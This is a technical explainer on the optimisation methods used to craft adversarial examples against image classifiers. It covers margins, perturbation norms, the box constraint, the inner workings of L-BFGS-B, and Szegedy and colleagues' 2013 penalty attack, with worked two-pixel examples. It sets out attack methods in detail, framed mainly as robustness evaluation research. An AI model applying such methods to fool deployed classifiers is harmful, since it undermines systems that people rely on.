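# Optimisation methods for generating adversarial examples: L-BFGS-B, projected gradient descent and their successors

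## The optimisation problem behind an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The input is usually an image. Its pixels change by amounts too small to notice, but a classifier that recognised the object before now puts it in the wrong class. The concern predates modern neural networks. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trace it to spammers who altered their emails to get past filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and found them for the best image classifiers of the time.

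Researchers make adversarial examples mainly to measure how robust a model is, and also to train models that resist them. Both uses require finding a harmful change among an enormous number of harmless ones, which is an optimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues solved it with L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser that keeps every variable within fixed limits. Many later attacks use projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps and moves it back whenever it gets too far from the original. The robustness that a study reports depends partly on which optimiser it used.

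### Logits, margin and gradient

The classifier receives a digital image as a list x of d numbers, which by convention run from 0 to 1. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, but for simplicity we call each number a pixel. The classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest logit. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities.

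Write z_k(x) for the logit of class k and y for the correct class. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit:

m(x) = z_y(x) − max z_k(x), taken over all k ≠ y

The model classifies an input correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. The points where the margin is zero form the decision boundary.

Training needs a smoother measure of error, a loss L. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With two classes it reduces to log(1 + e^(−m)), so the loss grows as the margin m shrinks.

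The gradient of this loss with respect to the input makes attacks practical. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through each layer to find how every weight affects the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and extends the same calculation back to the input pixels. This gives one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The calculation takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

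The gradient also helps explain why tiny changes do so much damage. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size w. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by ε·w·n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each moves by only ε, and even a small 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 inputs. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

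### Two ways to state the problem

"Slightly" needs a definition. Call the difference between the changed input and the original the perturbation, δ. Four norms are in common use for its size:

- **L0** counts the pixels that changed, by however much. Picture a few specks on an otherwise untouched image.
- **L1** adds up the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|. This is the total amount of brightness moved.
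- **L2** is √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the straight-line distance between the two images as points in space.
- **L∞** is the largest single change. Picture a faint film over the whole image, nowhere thicker than a set limit.

None of these norms matches human perception well. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) acknowledges this but uses three of them because earlier work did. Typical limits differ greatly between norms. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 images, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reference values as 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. The last is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. Some papers write it as 8, so the units are worth checking.

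The changed image must also be valid, so every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. This is the box constraint, x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

With these pieces an attacker can ask for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to m(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

This is the minimum-norm problem, and Szegedy and colleagues posed a version of it in 2013. The constraint allows a margin of exactly zero because, if the margin had to be strictly negative, any valid perturbation could be shortened slightly, so there would be no smallest one.

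Alternatively, the attacker can fix a perturbation budget ε in advance and do as much harm as possible within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centred *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* on this fixed-budget problem. They used it both to attack models and, as an inner step of training, to make them more resistant to attack.

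*AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, treats the minimum-norm and fixed-budget problems as two sides of one trade-off, since a larger perturbation generally produces a more confident mistake. Their solutions are also related. If the smallest harmful perturbation for an image has size 0.3, the image is safe at every budget below 0.3 and at none above it. Exact minimum-norm distances for a whole test set would therefore give the model's robustness at every ε, whereas a fixed-budget attack gives it at only one. Finding the minimum distances with a fixed-budget attack requires a search over budgets.

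*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the minimum-norm problem as non-convex and NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier, which in practice rules out an exact solution for large networks. Its objective is a simple distance, but its misclassification constraint is difficult to handle, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls that constraint highly nonlinear. The fixed-budget problem moves the network from the constraints into the objective, so the constraints are easy to satisfy but the objective is hard to maximise.

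### A two-pixel example

A model small enough to solve by hand shows what the box does. Take an image with two pixels, x = (0.1, 0.6), and a classifier whose margin is

m(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.3

The model is correct while m > 0. Here m = 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.5, so it starts out correct. The gradient of the margin is (2, 1) everywhere, so darkening either pixel lowers the margin, and darkening the first lowers it twice as much as darkening the second by the same amount.

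For a linear model without the box constraint, Hein and Andriushchenko show that the exact distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm is L2 for L2 distances, L1 for L∞ distances and L∞ for L1 distances. Here the margin is 0.5 and the gradient's L2 norm is √5, so the L2 distance is 0.5/√5 ≈ 0.224. The nearest boundary point is (−0.1, 0.5), directly opposite the gradient from the starting point.

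But the first pixel is now negative, so this is not a valid image. Clipping, which sets any pixel below 0 to 0, gives (0, 0.5). The margin there is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the model classifies the image correctly again and the attack fails.

An adversarial example does exist, though. Once the first pixel reaches 0 it has nothing more to give, and the second has to make up the shortfall by falling to 0.3. The nearest valid boundary point is (0, 0.3), at distance √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.316. Finding it means taking the box into account while choosing the direction, and clipping afterwards comes too late. The same thing happens in other norms:

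| Norm | Smallest perturbation, ignoring the box | Smallest perturbation, respecting the box |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 pixel (either one) | 1 pixel (only the second, lowered to 0.1) |
| L1 | 0.25, at (−0.15, 0.6) | 0.4, at (0, 0.3) |
| L2 | 0.224, at (−0.1, 0.5) | 0.316, at (0, 0.3) |
| L∞ | 0.167, at (−0.067, 0.433) | 0.3, at (0, 0.3) |

The smallest L∞ budget that works is therefore 0.3, nearly twice what the unconstrained formula predicts. Quick estimates that ignore the limits on pixel values make the same error. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) ranks training images by m − ε‖∇m‖₁, a first-order estimate of the lowest margin an L∞ attacker can reach. For the two-pixel image and ε = 0.2, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.1, which would mean a misclassification, but the worst valid image within that budget, (0, 0.4), still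 has a margin of 0.1. This error hardly matters for a rough ranking, but it would matter a lot in a reported distance.

Real networks are nonlinear, so an attack has to recompute the gradient as it changes the image. Many images also have large areas of pure black or white, where pixel values are already at a bound of the box constraint.

### What the attacker knows, wants and spends

Most of the research assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the loss and any defence, and can compute gradients, but can change only the input. Few real attackers have this much access. Carlini and Wagner defended the assumption as conservative but realistic, because an attacker who can only query the model can train a substitute, attack that, and often use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

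An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack replaces this misclassification condition with one that requires the model to predict a particular class, t. Targeted attacks are harder, to a degree that depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner reported separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. Two papers that both report "targeted" results may have measured different things if they chose their targets differently.

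Targeting a specific class is useful even to an attacker who does not care which mistake the model makes. Scionis and colleagues, in addition to their ordinary runs, aim the optimiser at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn and accept any misclassification. The search takes a different path for each target, and one path may succeed where another stalls.

The usual unit of computation for these attacks is the query, which is one forward or one backward pass through the model. A plain gradient step takes two queries, one forward to compute the loss and one backward to compute the gradient. Cinà and colleagues point out that counting iterations instead is misleading, because some attacks include restarts or a search over their own settings in each iteration. The totals get large. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues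 (2025) estimate that running 1,000 iterations on every test image in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, takes as many passes as training on ImageNet for 100 epochs.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Evaluations usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. This figure depends on the attack used. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a failed attack does not show whether no such example exists within the budget or the optimiser missed it.

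So the error runs in one direction. Measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true figure, the share of inputs that no allowed perturbation can break, but never lower. A minimum-norm attack likewise returns a distance at least as large as the real minimum. In the two-pixel example, an evaluator with an L2 budget of 0.35 who clips at the end would record the image as robust, although a valid adversarial example sits at 0.316. (The guarantee holds only for valid images. An evaluator who forgets the box altogether would report 0.224, which makes the model look weaker than it is.)

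Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, compare robustness measured with an attack to ordinary test loss. Test loss is an unbiased estimate that may come out too high or too low, and more data reduces the error, but more data doesn't correct the error caused by a weak attack. One of the defences they re-examined, a denoiser for ImageNet classifiers, had kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation but kept 0% under their stronger attack.

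For small networks, an attack's results can be compared with an exact answer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote the search as a problem whose solver returns, for each image, either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. They compared this method with projected gradient descent on classifiers of handwritten digits. For a network with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attack found errors on 4.11% of test images, against a true figure of 4.38%. For a network of the same design with a budget of 0.4, it found errors on 39.22%, against a true 48.98%, so the attack alone would have suggested a robust accuracy of about 61% when the real figure was 51%. The attack was most likely to miss images whose nearest adversarial example lay just inside the budget, because the region containing adversarial examples is then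 small.

These networks had 4,804 hidden units, tiny by current standards, and the exact method does not scale to large models. Proof methods that need less computation can give lower bounds on robustness, but these tend to be loose. On the small digit classifiers for which Tjeng and colleagues could compute the true safe L∞ distance, the best distance that such methods certified was less than half of it.

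## How L-BFGS-B minimises a function inside a box

L-BFGS-B minimises a smooth function of many variables, each with a lower and an upper limit. Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno independently published the core method, BFGS, in 1970. The L stands for limited memory and the final B for bounds. Engineers still use L-BFGS-B outside machine learning, and *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic design, includes it among its optimisers. In an attack, the variables are the pixel values and the limits are 0 and 1. The function f adds the size of the perturbation to a penalty that falls as the model gets closer to a mistake. The 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues had this form.

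### Newton's method and its cost

The negative gradient −g gives the direction of steepest descent but not how far to go. For example, the function f = x₁² + 100x₂² forms a long, narrow valley. Gradient descent with a fixed step size converges in the steep x₂ direction only if the step size is below 0.01, which shrinks x₁ by less than 2% per iteration.

Newton's method avoids the problem by using second derivatives. The d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian ∇²f, describes how the gradient changes as x moves. Newton's method approximates f near the current point by a quadratic function with the same gradient and Hessian, then moves to that function's minimum. The step is

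p = −(∇²f)⁻¹ g

In the valley, this divides the first component of the gradient by 2 and the second by 200, so one step reaches the minimum.

The Hessian is far too large to use for images. A 299-by-299 colour image, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 variables. Its Hessian has about 72 billion entries, or 288 gigabytes at four bytes each. For each step, estimating these entries from differences between gradients takes roughly one extra gradient per variable, and solving for p by elimination then takes about d³/3, or 6 × 10¹⁵, multiplications.

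### Estimating curvature from past gradients

Quasi-Newton methods, of which BFGS is the best known, estimate the curvature from gradients they have already computed. Each step from x_k to x_{k+1} yields a pair of vectors, the change in position and the change in gradient:

s = x_{k+1} − x_k and y = g_{k+1} − g_k

Let s be the step between two iterates and y the resulting change in the gradient. In one dimension, y/s estimates the second derivative. In d dimensions, a quadratic function satisfies ∇²f·s = y exactly. A quasi-Newton method therefore requires its estimate H of the inverse Hessian to satisfy the secant condition, Hy = s.

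Many matrices satisfy the secant condition, since it supplies only d equations for a matrix with d² entries. BFGS gets one of them by modifying the previous estimate:

H_new = (I − ρsyᵀ) H (I − ρysᵀ) + ρssᵀ, where ρ = 1/(yᵀs)

The update works because multiplying H_new by y gives s. The right-hand bracket turns y into zero, leaving only the last term, which becomes s. If yᵀs is positive, the update also keeps H positive definite, so −Hg points downhill.

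Asl and Overton (2020) summarise the classical theory in *Behavior of Limited Memory BFGS when Applied to Nonsmooth Functions*. On a twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex function (bowl-shaped everywhere), BFGS converges to the minimum. Under a further condition on the Hessian, it converges superlinearly, meaning that the error shrinks by a growing factor at each step. BFGS does not need second derivatives, but H still has d² entries and takes 288 gigabytes to store.

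### The two-loop recursion

The limited-memory version, L-BFGS, never forms H. It stores only the last M pairs (s, y) and computes the product Hg directly from them. (The software calls this number m, which here already stands for the margin.) The result is the same as applying M BFGS updates to a simple starting matrix γI. Chen, in *Lecture 23*, sets out the calculation, known as the two-loop recursion:

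1. Set q = g.
2. For each stored pair, from newest to oldest, compute αᵢ = ρᵢsᵢᵀq and replace q by q − αᵢyᵢ.
3. Set r = γq, where γ = sᵀy / yᵀy for the newest pair.
4. For each stored pair, from oldest to newest, compute β = ρᵢyᵢᵀr and replace r by r + (αᵢ − β)sᵢ.
5. Move in the direction −r.

Line 2 uses the fact that moving by −αs changes the gradient by about −αy. With this α, the remaining gradient q has no slope along s, so the move −αs has dealt with that direction. Line 3 treats this remaining gradient as if the curvature were the same in every direction. Line 4 adds back the moves set aside in line 2, using β to correct for movement already in r.

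The valley example shows the effect of a single stored pair. Suppose the algorithm has stored s = (0, 1) and y = (0, 200) and is now at (1, 1), where g = (2, 200). Then α = 1, which leaves q = (2, 0). With γ = 0.005, line 3 gives r = (0.01, 0), and line 4 adds s to give r = (0.01, 1). Newton's method would give (1, 1), so the limited-memory direction is exactly right along x₂, where a past step measured the curvature, but a hundred times too short along x₁. A second pair along x₁ would correct the x₁ component.

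The recursion takes 4Md multiplications, plus d for line 3. With M = 10, SciPy's default, that is about 11 million for the 299-by-299 image, far fewer than one pass through a large image classifier needs. The whole workspace is also small, at about 6.4 million numbers, or 52 megabytes in double precision, according to the formula in the documentation of *Algorithm 778* (1997), the original Fortran code for L-BFGS-B.

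The same documentation recommends between 3 and 20 pairs. The best choice depends on the problem, as Nocedal and Wright show in *Large-Scale Unconstrained Optimization*. On one test function with 1,000 variables, L-BFGS had not converged after 999 evaluations with 5 pairs but needed 69 with 17. On another, going from 3 pairs to 29 nearly halved the evaluations but almost tripled the running time, because the extra arithmetic took longer than the saved evaluations would have. In an attack, each evaluation is a pass through a network, so saving evaluations should usually matter more than saving arithmetic.

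Because L-BFGS discards old pairs, it generally loses superlinear convergence and is slow on problems whose curvature varies widely between directions. Liu and Nocedal proved in *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization* that it converges on uniformly convex functions, but the loss of a neural network is not uniformly convex.

### Adding the bounds

Clipping an unconstrained step can make it a bad step, as the two-pixel example showed. Stopping each step at the first bound it meets keeps the image valid, but may take one iteration for every pixel that ends up at a bound. *An L-BFGS-B-NS Optimizer for Non-Smooth Functions* (Henao, 2014) gives this potentially large number of iterations as the reason for a method that can bring many variables to their bounds at once.

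Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, supplied such a method; the 1995 journal version added Ciyou Zhu as an author. Each iteration begins with a quadratic model of f around the current point x_k:

q(x) = f(x_k) + gᵀ(x − x_k) + ½(x − x_k)ᵀB(x − x_k)

Here B estimates the Hessian itself, not its inverse. The algorithm builds it from the stored pairs as B = θI − WKWᵀ, where θ = 1/γ, W has d rows and only 2M columns, and K is a 2M-by-2M matrix. It computes with θ, W and K and never forms the full matrix B.

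**The projected gradient path.** The algorithm follows the steepest descent direction and clips as it goes, which traces the path x(t) = clip(x_k − tg) for t ≥ 0. Each pixel moves at a constant rate until it reaches a bound, and then stays there while the others continue. Pixel i stops at its breakpoint:

tᵢ = xᵢ/gᵢ if gᵢ > 0, and tᵢ = (xᵢ − 1)/gᵢ if gᵢ < 0

A pixel with zero gradient never moves. A black pixel that the gradient would make darker doesn't move either, because its breakpoint is zero.

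The generalised Cauchy point is the first local minimum of the model along the path. Between two breakpoints the path is straight, so the model along it is a parabola in t. The algorithm sorts the breakpoints and examines the segments in order. If the parabola reaches its lowest point within the current segment, the search ends there. If the model is still falling at the end of the segment, the algorithm fixes the pixel that has just reached its bound, updates the slope and curvature, and moves to the next segment.

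With 268,203 pixels, there can be up to 268,203 segments, so recomputing the slope from scratch on each one would be too slow. Byrd and colleagues avoid this by updating a few vectors of length 2M whenever a pixel stops. After the first segment, which takes work proportional to d, each segment takes work proportional to M².

**Minimising over the free variables.** The pixels that are at a bound when the algorithm reaches the Cauchy point form the active set, and they stay fixed for the rest of the iteration. The Cauchy point lies on a steepest descent path, which makes poor use of the curvature estimate. The algorithm therefore minimises the model again from the Cauchy point, moving only the other, free pixels. This requires solving only a small system of equations, because B is a multiple of the identity plus a correction built from 2M columns.

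The original method ignores the bounds during this second minimisation. If the solution lies outside the box, the method moves back in a straight line towards the Cauchy point until every pixel is valid, so one pixel close to its bound can shorten the move for all the others. Version 3.0, released in 2011, first clips the solution to the box, and shortens the move as before only if the clipped step does not point downhill. According to the documentation of *lbfgsb.f90*, a modernised version of the code, this relatively simple change improved performance significantly.

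Software packages use different versions of L-BFGS-B. SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, uses a translation of version 3.0, while the statistics software R uses version 2.3. Two studies that both report using "L-BFGS-B" may therefore have run different algorithms.

**The line search.** The model is only an approximation, so the algorithm has to check the proposed step p against the real function. It tries the full step first and then other lengths a, until f has fallen enough and the slope has flattened enough:

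f(x_k + ap) ≤ f(x_k) + c₁a·gᵀp

|g(x_k + ap)ᵀp| ≤ c₂|gᵀp|

The first inequality is the Armijo condition and the second is the strong Wolfe condition. Common values are c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.9. The Wolfe condition ensures that yᵀs is positive, which the BFGS update needs. If a bound stops the step before the slope has flattened, the algorithm accepts a step that meets only the Armijo condition. It then discards the pair (s, y) if yᵀs is too small.

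The algorithm stops when f has almost stopped falling or when the projected gradient is close to zero. The projected gradient leaves out any component that would push a pixel past its bound.

Byrd and colleagues compared L-BFGS-B with LANCELOT, an established optimiser, on problems with up to 2,000 variables. L-BFGS-B usually took less time per iteration but often needed more iterations, and LANCELOT identified the correct active set sooner.

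### The two-pixel example

The example from the previous section has the image (0.1, 0.6) and the margin m = 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.3. Suppose the attacker minimises

f(δ) = ‖δ‖² + 0.4·max(m(x + δ), 0)

The second term penalises a positive margin. At δ = (0, 0) the gradient is (0.8, 0.4). Where the margin is positive, the exact Hessian is 2I, so the curvature is 2 in every direction.

The path starts as δ(t) = (−0.8t, −0.4t). The first pixel reaches 0 at t = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the second would reach 0 at t = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. On the first segment the slope of the model is −0.8 + 1.6t, which is still −0.6 at t = 0.125, so the minimum is at a later t. After t = 0.125 only the second pixel moves, and the slope becomes −0.16 + 0.32t, which reaches zero at t = 0.5.

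| t | δ | Image | f | Slope just after t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.125 | (−0.1, −0.05) | (0, 0.55) | 0.1125 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | (−0.1, −0.2) | (0, 0.4) | 0.09 | 0 |

The generalised Cauchy point is δ = (−0.1, −0.2), with the first pixel in the active set. Minimising over the second pixel changes nothing, because that pixel already reached its best value along the path. This point is the minimum of f inside the box, but the margin there is 0.1, so the model still classifies the image correctly. The weight of 0.4 was too small. A weight of 0.6 would move the minimum to (0, 0.3), the nearest adversarial example in L2.

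A real run starts with no stored pairs, so B is the identity. The model then has a curvature of 1 instead of the exact value, 2, and puts the Cauchy point too far away, at δ = (−0.1, −0.4). The function is lower there (0.17), but the slope along the step has gone from −0.24 to +0.34, which fails the strong Wolfe condition. Every shorter step that satisfies the condition leaves the margin positive, and there the gradient changes by exactly twice the change in position. The first stored pair therefore gives θ = 2, and the second iteration lands on (−0.1, −0.2).

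### Where neural networks strain the assumptions

L-BFGS-B assumes that f is smooth, but many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) and so have a kink at z = 0. The logits of a network built from such units and linear layers are piecewise linear in the pixels, with zero curvature between kinks. Any curvature in the stored pairs therefore comes from the loss, the distance term, or crossing a kink.

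The example's objective has a kink where the margin reaches zero. With a weight of 0.8, the minimum lies on this kink, at the image (0, 0.3). The slope with respect to the second pixel is +0.2 just on the correctly classified side and −0.6 just on the other. Because the slope doesn't approach zero near the minimum, the algorithm cannot recognise the minimum by a flat slope or a small projected gradient.

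Henao tested the standard L-BFGS-B code on a function with bounds and an exponent p that controls its smoothness. At p = 2 the code reached the minimum. At p = 1, where the function has kinks, the line search failed in the first iteration of all 15 runs, after 21 evaluations. On the smallest of these problems, the code stopped at a function value of about 151,000, while Henao's modified version for nonsmooth functions reached 4,826. Asl and Overton found that L-BFGS often breaks down on nonsmooth convex functions where full BFGS does not, and they recommend applying L-BFGS to a smooth approximation instead.

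These test functions were designed to be difficult, with kinks at or near the minimum. A network's kinks are scattered, and many are too slight to matter over a single step. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, used L-BFGS to produce adversarial examples for VGG16, a large ReLU network, so the method can work despite kinks.

Some defences add random noise to the input or the network, so the same image gives a different gradient each time. This makes estimates of curvature unreliable. If the true curvature is 2 and a step has length 0.01, the gradient should change by 0.02. But if each of the two gradients can be off by 0.05, the measured curvature can be anything from −8 to 12. Shorter steps make this worse, because the true change shrinks and the noise does not. Noise can also mislead the line search, which compares values of f that may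 differ only by chance.

Iteration counts understate the work in an attack, because a line search can try several steps per iteration and each trial step takes two queries. On the smooth version of Henao's function with 100 variables, the standard code took 25 iterations and 28 evaluations with 20 stored pairs, but 29 iterations and 131 evaluations with 5. For a network, those runs would take 56 and 262 queries.

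Attackers also want to process many images at once, because graphics processors work efficiently that way. Adding up the images' objectives and giving L-BFGS-B the sum as one large problem allows this, but it can slow convergence. One image's pixels don't affect another image's loss, so the true Hessian has zeros wherever it links two images, but the BFGS estimate can put nonzero values there. Irie, Watanabe and Onishi (2025), in *Batch Acquisition Function Evaluations and Decouple Optimizer Updates for Faster Bayesian Optimization*, measured the effect by minimising a standard five-variable test function from several starting points. L-BFGS-B took about 30 iterations with one starting point, about 50 with two combined, and more than 120 with five or ten combined. Plain gradient methods avoid this slowdown because the gradient of the sum separates exactly into the individual gradients.

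Irie and colleagues fixed this by evaluating all the points together but keeping a separate L-BFGS-B history and line search for each. Their method restored the original iteration counts and ran up to 1.5 times as fast as handling the points one after another. An attacker could do the same with images, but would have to store M pairs for every image in the batch. Some recent attacks instead use curvature only to set the step size, which requires much less memory.

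## The 2013 attack built on L-BFGS-B

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign an image to a class of their choice. Their minimum-norm problem was therefore a targeted one:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

Here f(x) is the class the network predicts and t is the target class. L-BFGS-B cannot solve this problem directly, because it can bound individual variables but cannot enforce a condition on the network's output. The predicted class also has no useful gradient, since it changes only at decision boundaries, where it switches abruptly.

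They used a penalty method instead, which drops the difficult constraint and adds a cost for violating it to the objective:

minimise c|δ| + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

The loss falls as the probability of the target class rises, and c sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. L-BFGS-B solves this problem for one value of c at a time, while an outer search tries different values. The outer search, which many papers call a line search, is separate from the line search inside each L-BFGS-B iteration.

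Later descriptions of the attack differ on the size term. Carlini and Wagner give it as the squared L2 norm, while Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, give it as the L∞ norm. The squared L2 norm suits L-BFGS-B better than the plain L2 norm, which is not differentiable at δ = 0, the starting point if the attack begins from the original image.

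### Which way to search

Because c multiplies the size term, a larger c gives a smaller perturbation. If c is very large, the unchanged image minimises the objective, and the attack fails. If c is close to zero, size hardly matters, and the optimiser keeps lowering the loss long after the image has crossed the boundary. The smallest adversarial perturbation therefore comes from the largest c at which the attack still succeeds.

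Yet Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they searched for the minimum c. Taken literally, this would favour the most distorted images. The perturbations they published are tiny, so the mistake is probably in the wording, not the experiments. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues repeat the mistake in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), where they keep c on the size term but describe raising c until the attack succeeds.

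*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2016) puts the constant on the loss instead of on the size of the perturbation, so the attack should use the smallest constant that produces an adversarial example. The two forms are equivalent, because dividing the objective by c turns a weight of c on the size into a weight of 1/c on the loss.

The two-pixel example also puts its weight, c, on the misclassification term, max(m, 0). For c between 0.1 and 0.6, the margin at the minimum is 0.3 − c/2, so 0.4 was too small and 0.6 is just enough to reach the boundary. Larger weights give the same image because the misclassification term is zero at the boundary and beyond it.

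Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so minimising it keeps moving the input after it has crossed the boundary. If log(1 + e^m) replaces max(m, 0), a weight of 1.2 moves the input to the boundary at (0, 0.3), but a weight of 2.4 moves it to (0, 0.07), which increases the perturbation from 0.316 to 0.54. With this loss, the weight has to be close to the smallest one that works to keep the perturbation small.

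Tabacof and Valle find it by doubling a very small weight until the attack succeeds. They then bisect, repeatedly testing the midpoint between a weight that fails and one that works and keeping the half that contains the switch. In the cross-entropy example, a search starting at 0.2 would fail at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, succeed at 1.6, and then close in on 1.2 by bisection. (Their lower limit starts at zero, so the first midpoint repeats the last weight that failed.) Each run starts from the previous run's perturbation, which saves iterations.

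### Why the penalty is exact only for convex losses

According to Szegedy and colleagues, the penalty method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but gives only an approximation for neural networks. A small example shows why. Take a two-class network, for which a target loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the attack has succeeded, and suppose there are only three candidate images:

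| Image | Perturbation size | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1.0 |
| Near | 2 | 0.6 |
| Far | 3 | 0.1 |

The near image is the right answer, but no weight C on the loss makes it the minimum. Its objective value is lower than the original's only if C is above 5, and lower than the far image's only if C is below 2. As C rises, the minimum jumps from the original to the far image at C ≈ 3.3, so the search returns a perturbation 50% larger than necessary.

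A convex loss rules this out. The image halfway between the original and the far image would have size 1.5 and a loss of at most 0.55, so it would be better than the near image in both size and loss. The best trade-offs between size and loss then form a convex curve, and each point on it is optimal for some weight.

Even with a convex loss, the method is guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation only if the input starts being classified as the target at a fixed value of the loss, as happens with two classes. With ten classes, the target can be the most likely class at a probability of 45% or 15%, so the perturbation that lowers cross-entropy most for its size may not be the smallest one that produces the target classification.

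With neural networks, L-BFGS-B may also stop at a local minimum, and the attack may fail at one weight after succeeding at a smaller one. Bisection can then settle on the wrong value.

Tabacof and Valle point out that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier. The images a linear classifier assigns to each class form a convex region. An untargeted attack can end anywhere outside the correct class's region, and with three or more classes the set of images outside it is generally not convex. An attacker could solve the problem for each target class and keep the result closest to the original image, but Tabacof and Valle thought this would take too much computation on ImageNet, so they chose targets at random.

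### What Szegedy and colleagues found

The attack found a visually similar adversarial example for every image tested. The tested networks included AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and QuocNet, which has about a billion parameters. In the examples printed in the paper, AlexNet classified every altered image as an ostrich.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(‖δ‖²/d). The distortion averaged 0.006508 over 64 adversarial images for AlexNet, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

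They ran more detailed tests on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each classifier they measured the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training images down to zero, then compared it with random Gaussian noise:

| Classifier | Test error | Distortion for 100% error | Error with noise of 0.1 | Error with noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
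| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Weight decay is a training penalty that keeps the weights small. Multiplying a distortion by √784 = 28 converts it to an L2 distance, so these averages range from about 1.6 to 3.9. The classifier that needed the largest perturbations also misclassified a fifth of ordinary test images.

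The comparison with noise shows how much a perturbation's direction matters. Noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either network with two hidden layers, but adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 made both fail on every image. In a space of 784 dimensions, only about 1/28 of a random perturbation's length typically lies along any one direction, so it does little to lower the margin. With noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%.

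Some adversarial examples also worked on other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the adversarial examples made for the first, against 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise.

### What Tabacof and Valle added

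Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Tabacof and Valle tested whether adversarial examples are isolated points.

Tabacof and Valle used the original Fortran code for L-BFGS-B, with 15 stored pairs and at most 150 iterations per run. Their problems ranged from 784 variables for MNIST to 146,523 for OverFeat, an ImageNet network. They argued that these problems were small enough for a method that estimates curvature, unlike training, which can involve hundreds of millions of weights. The bounds added little running time. According to the notes accompanying their code, the Fortran library is about as fast as the unbounded L-BFGS in Torch, the software they used for their networks.

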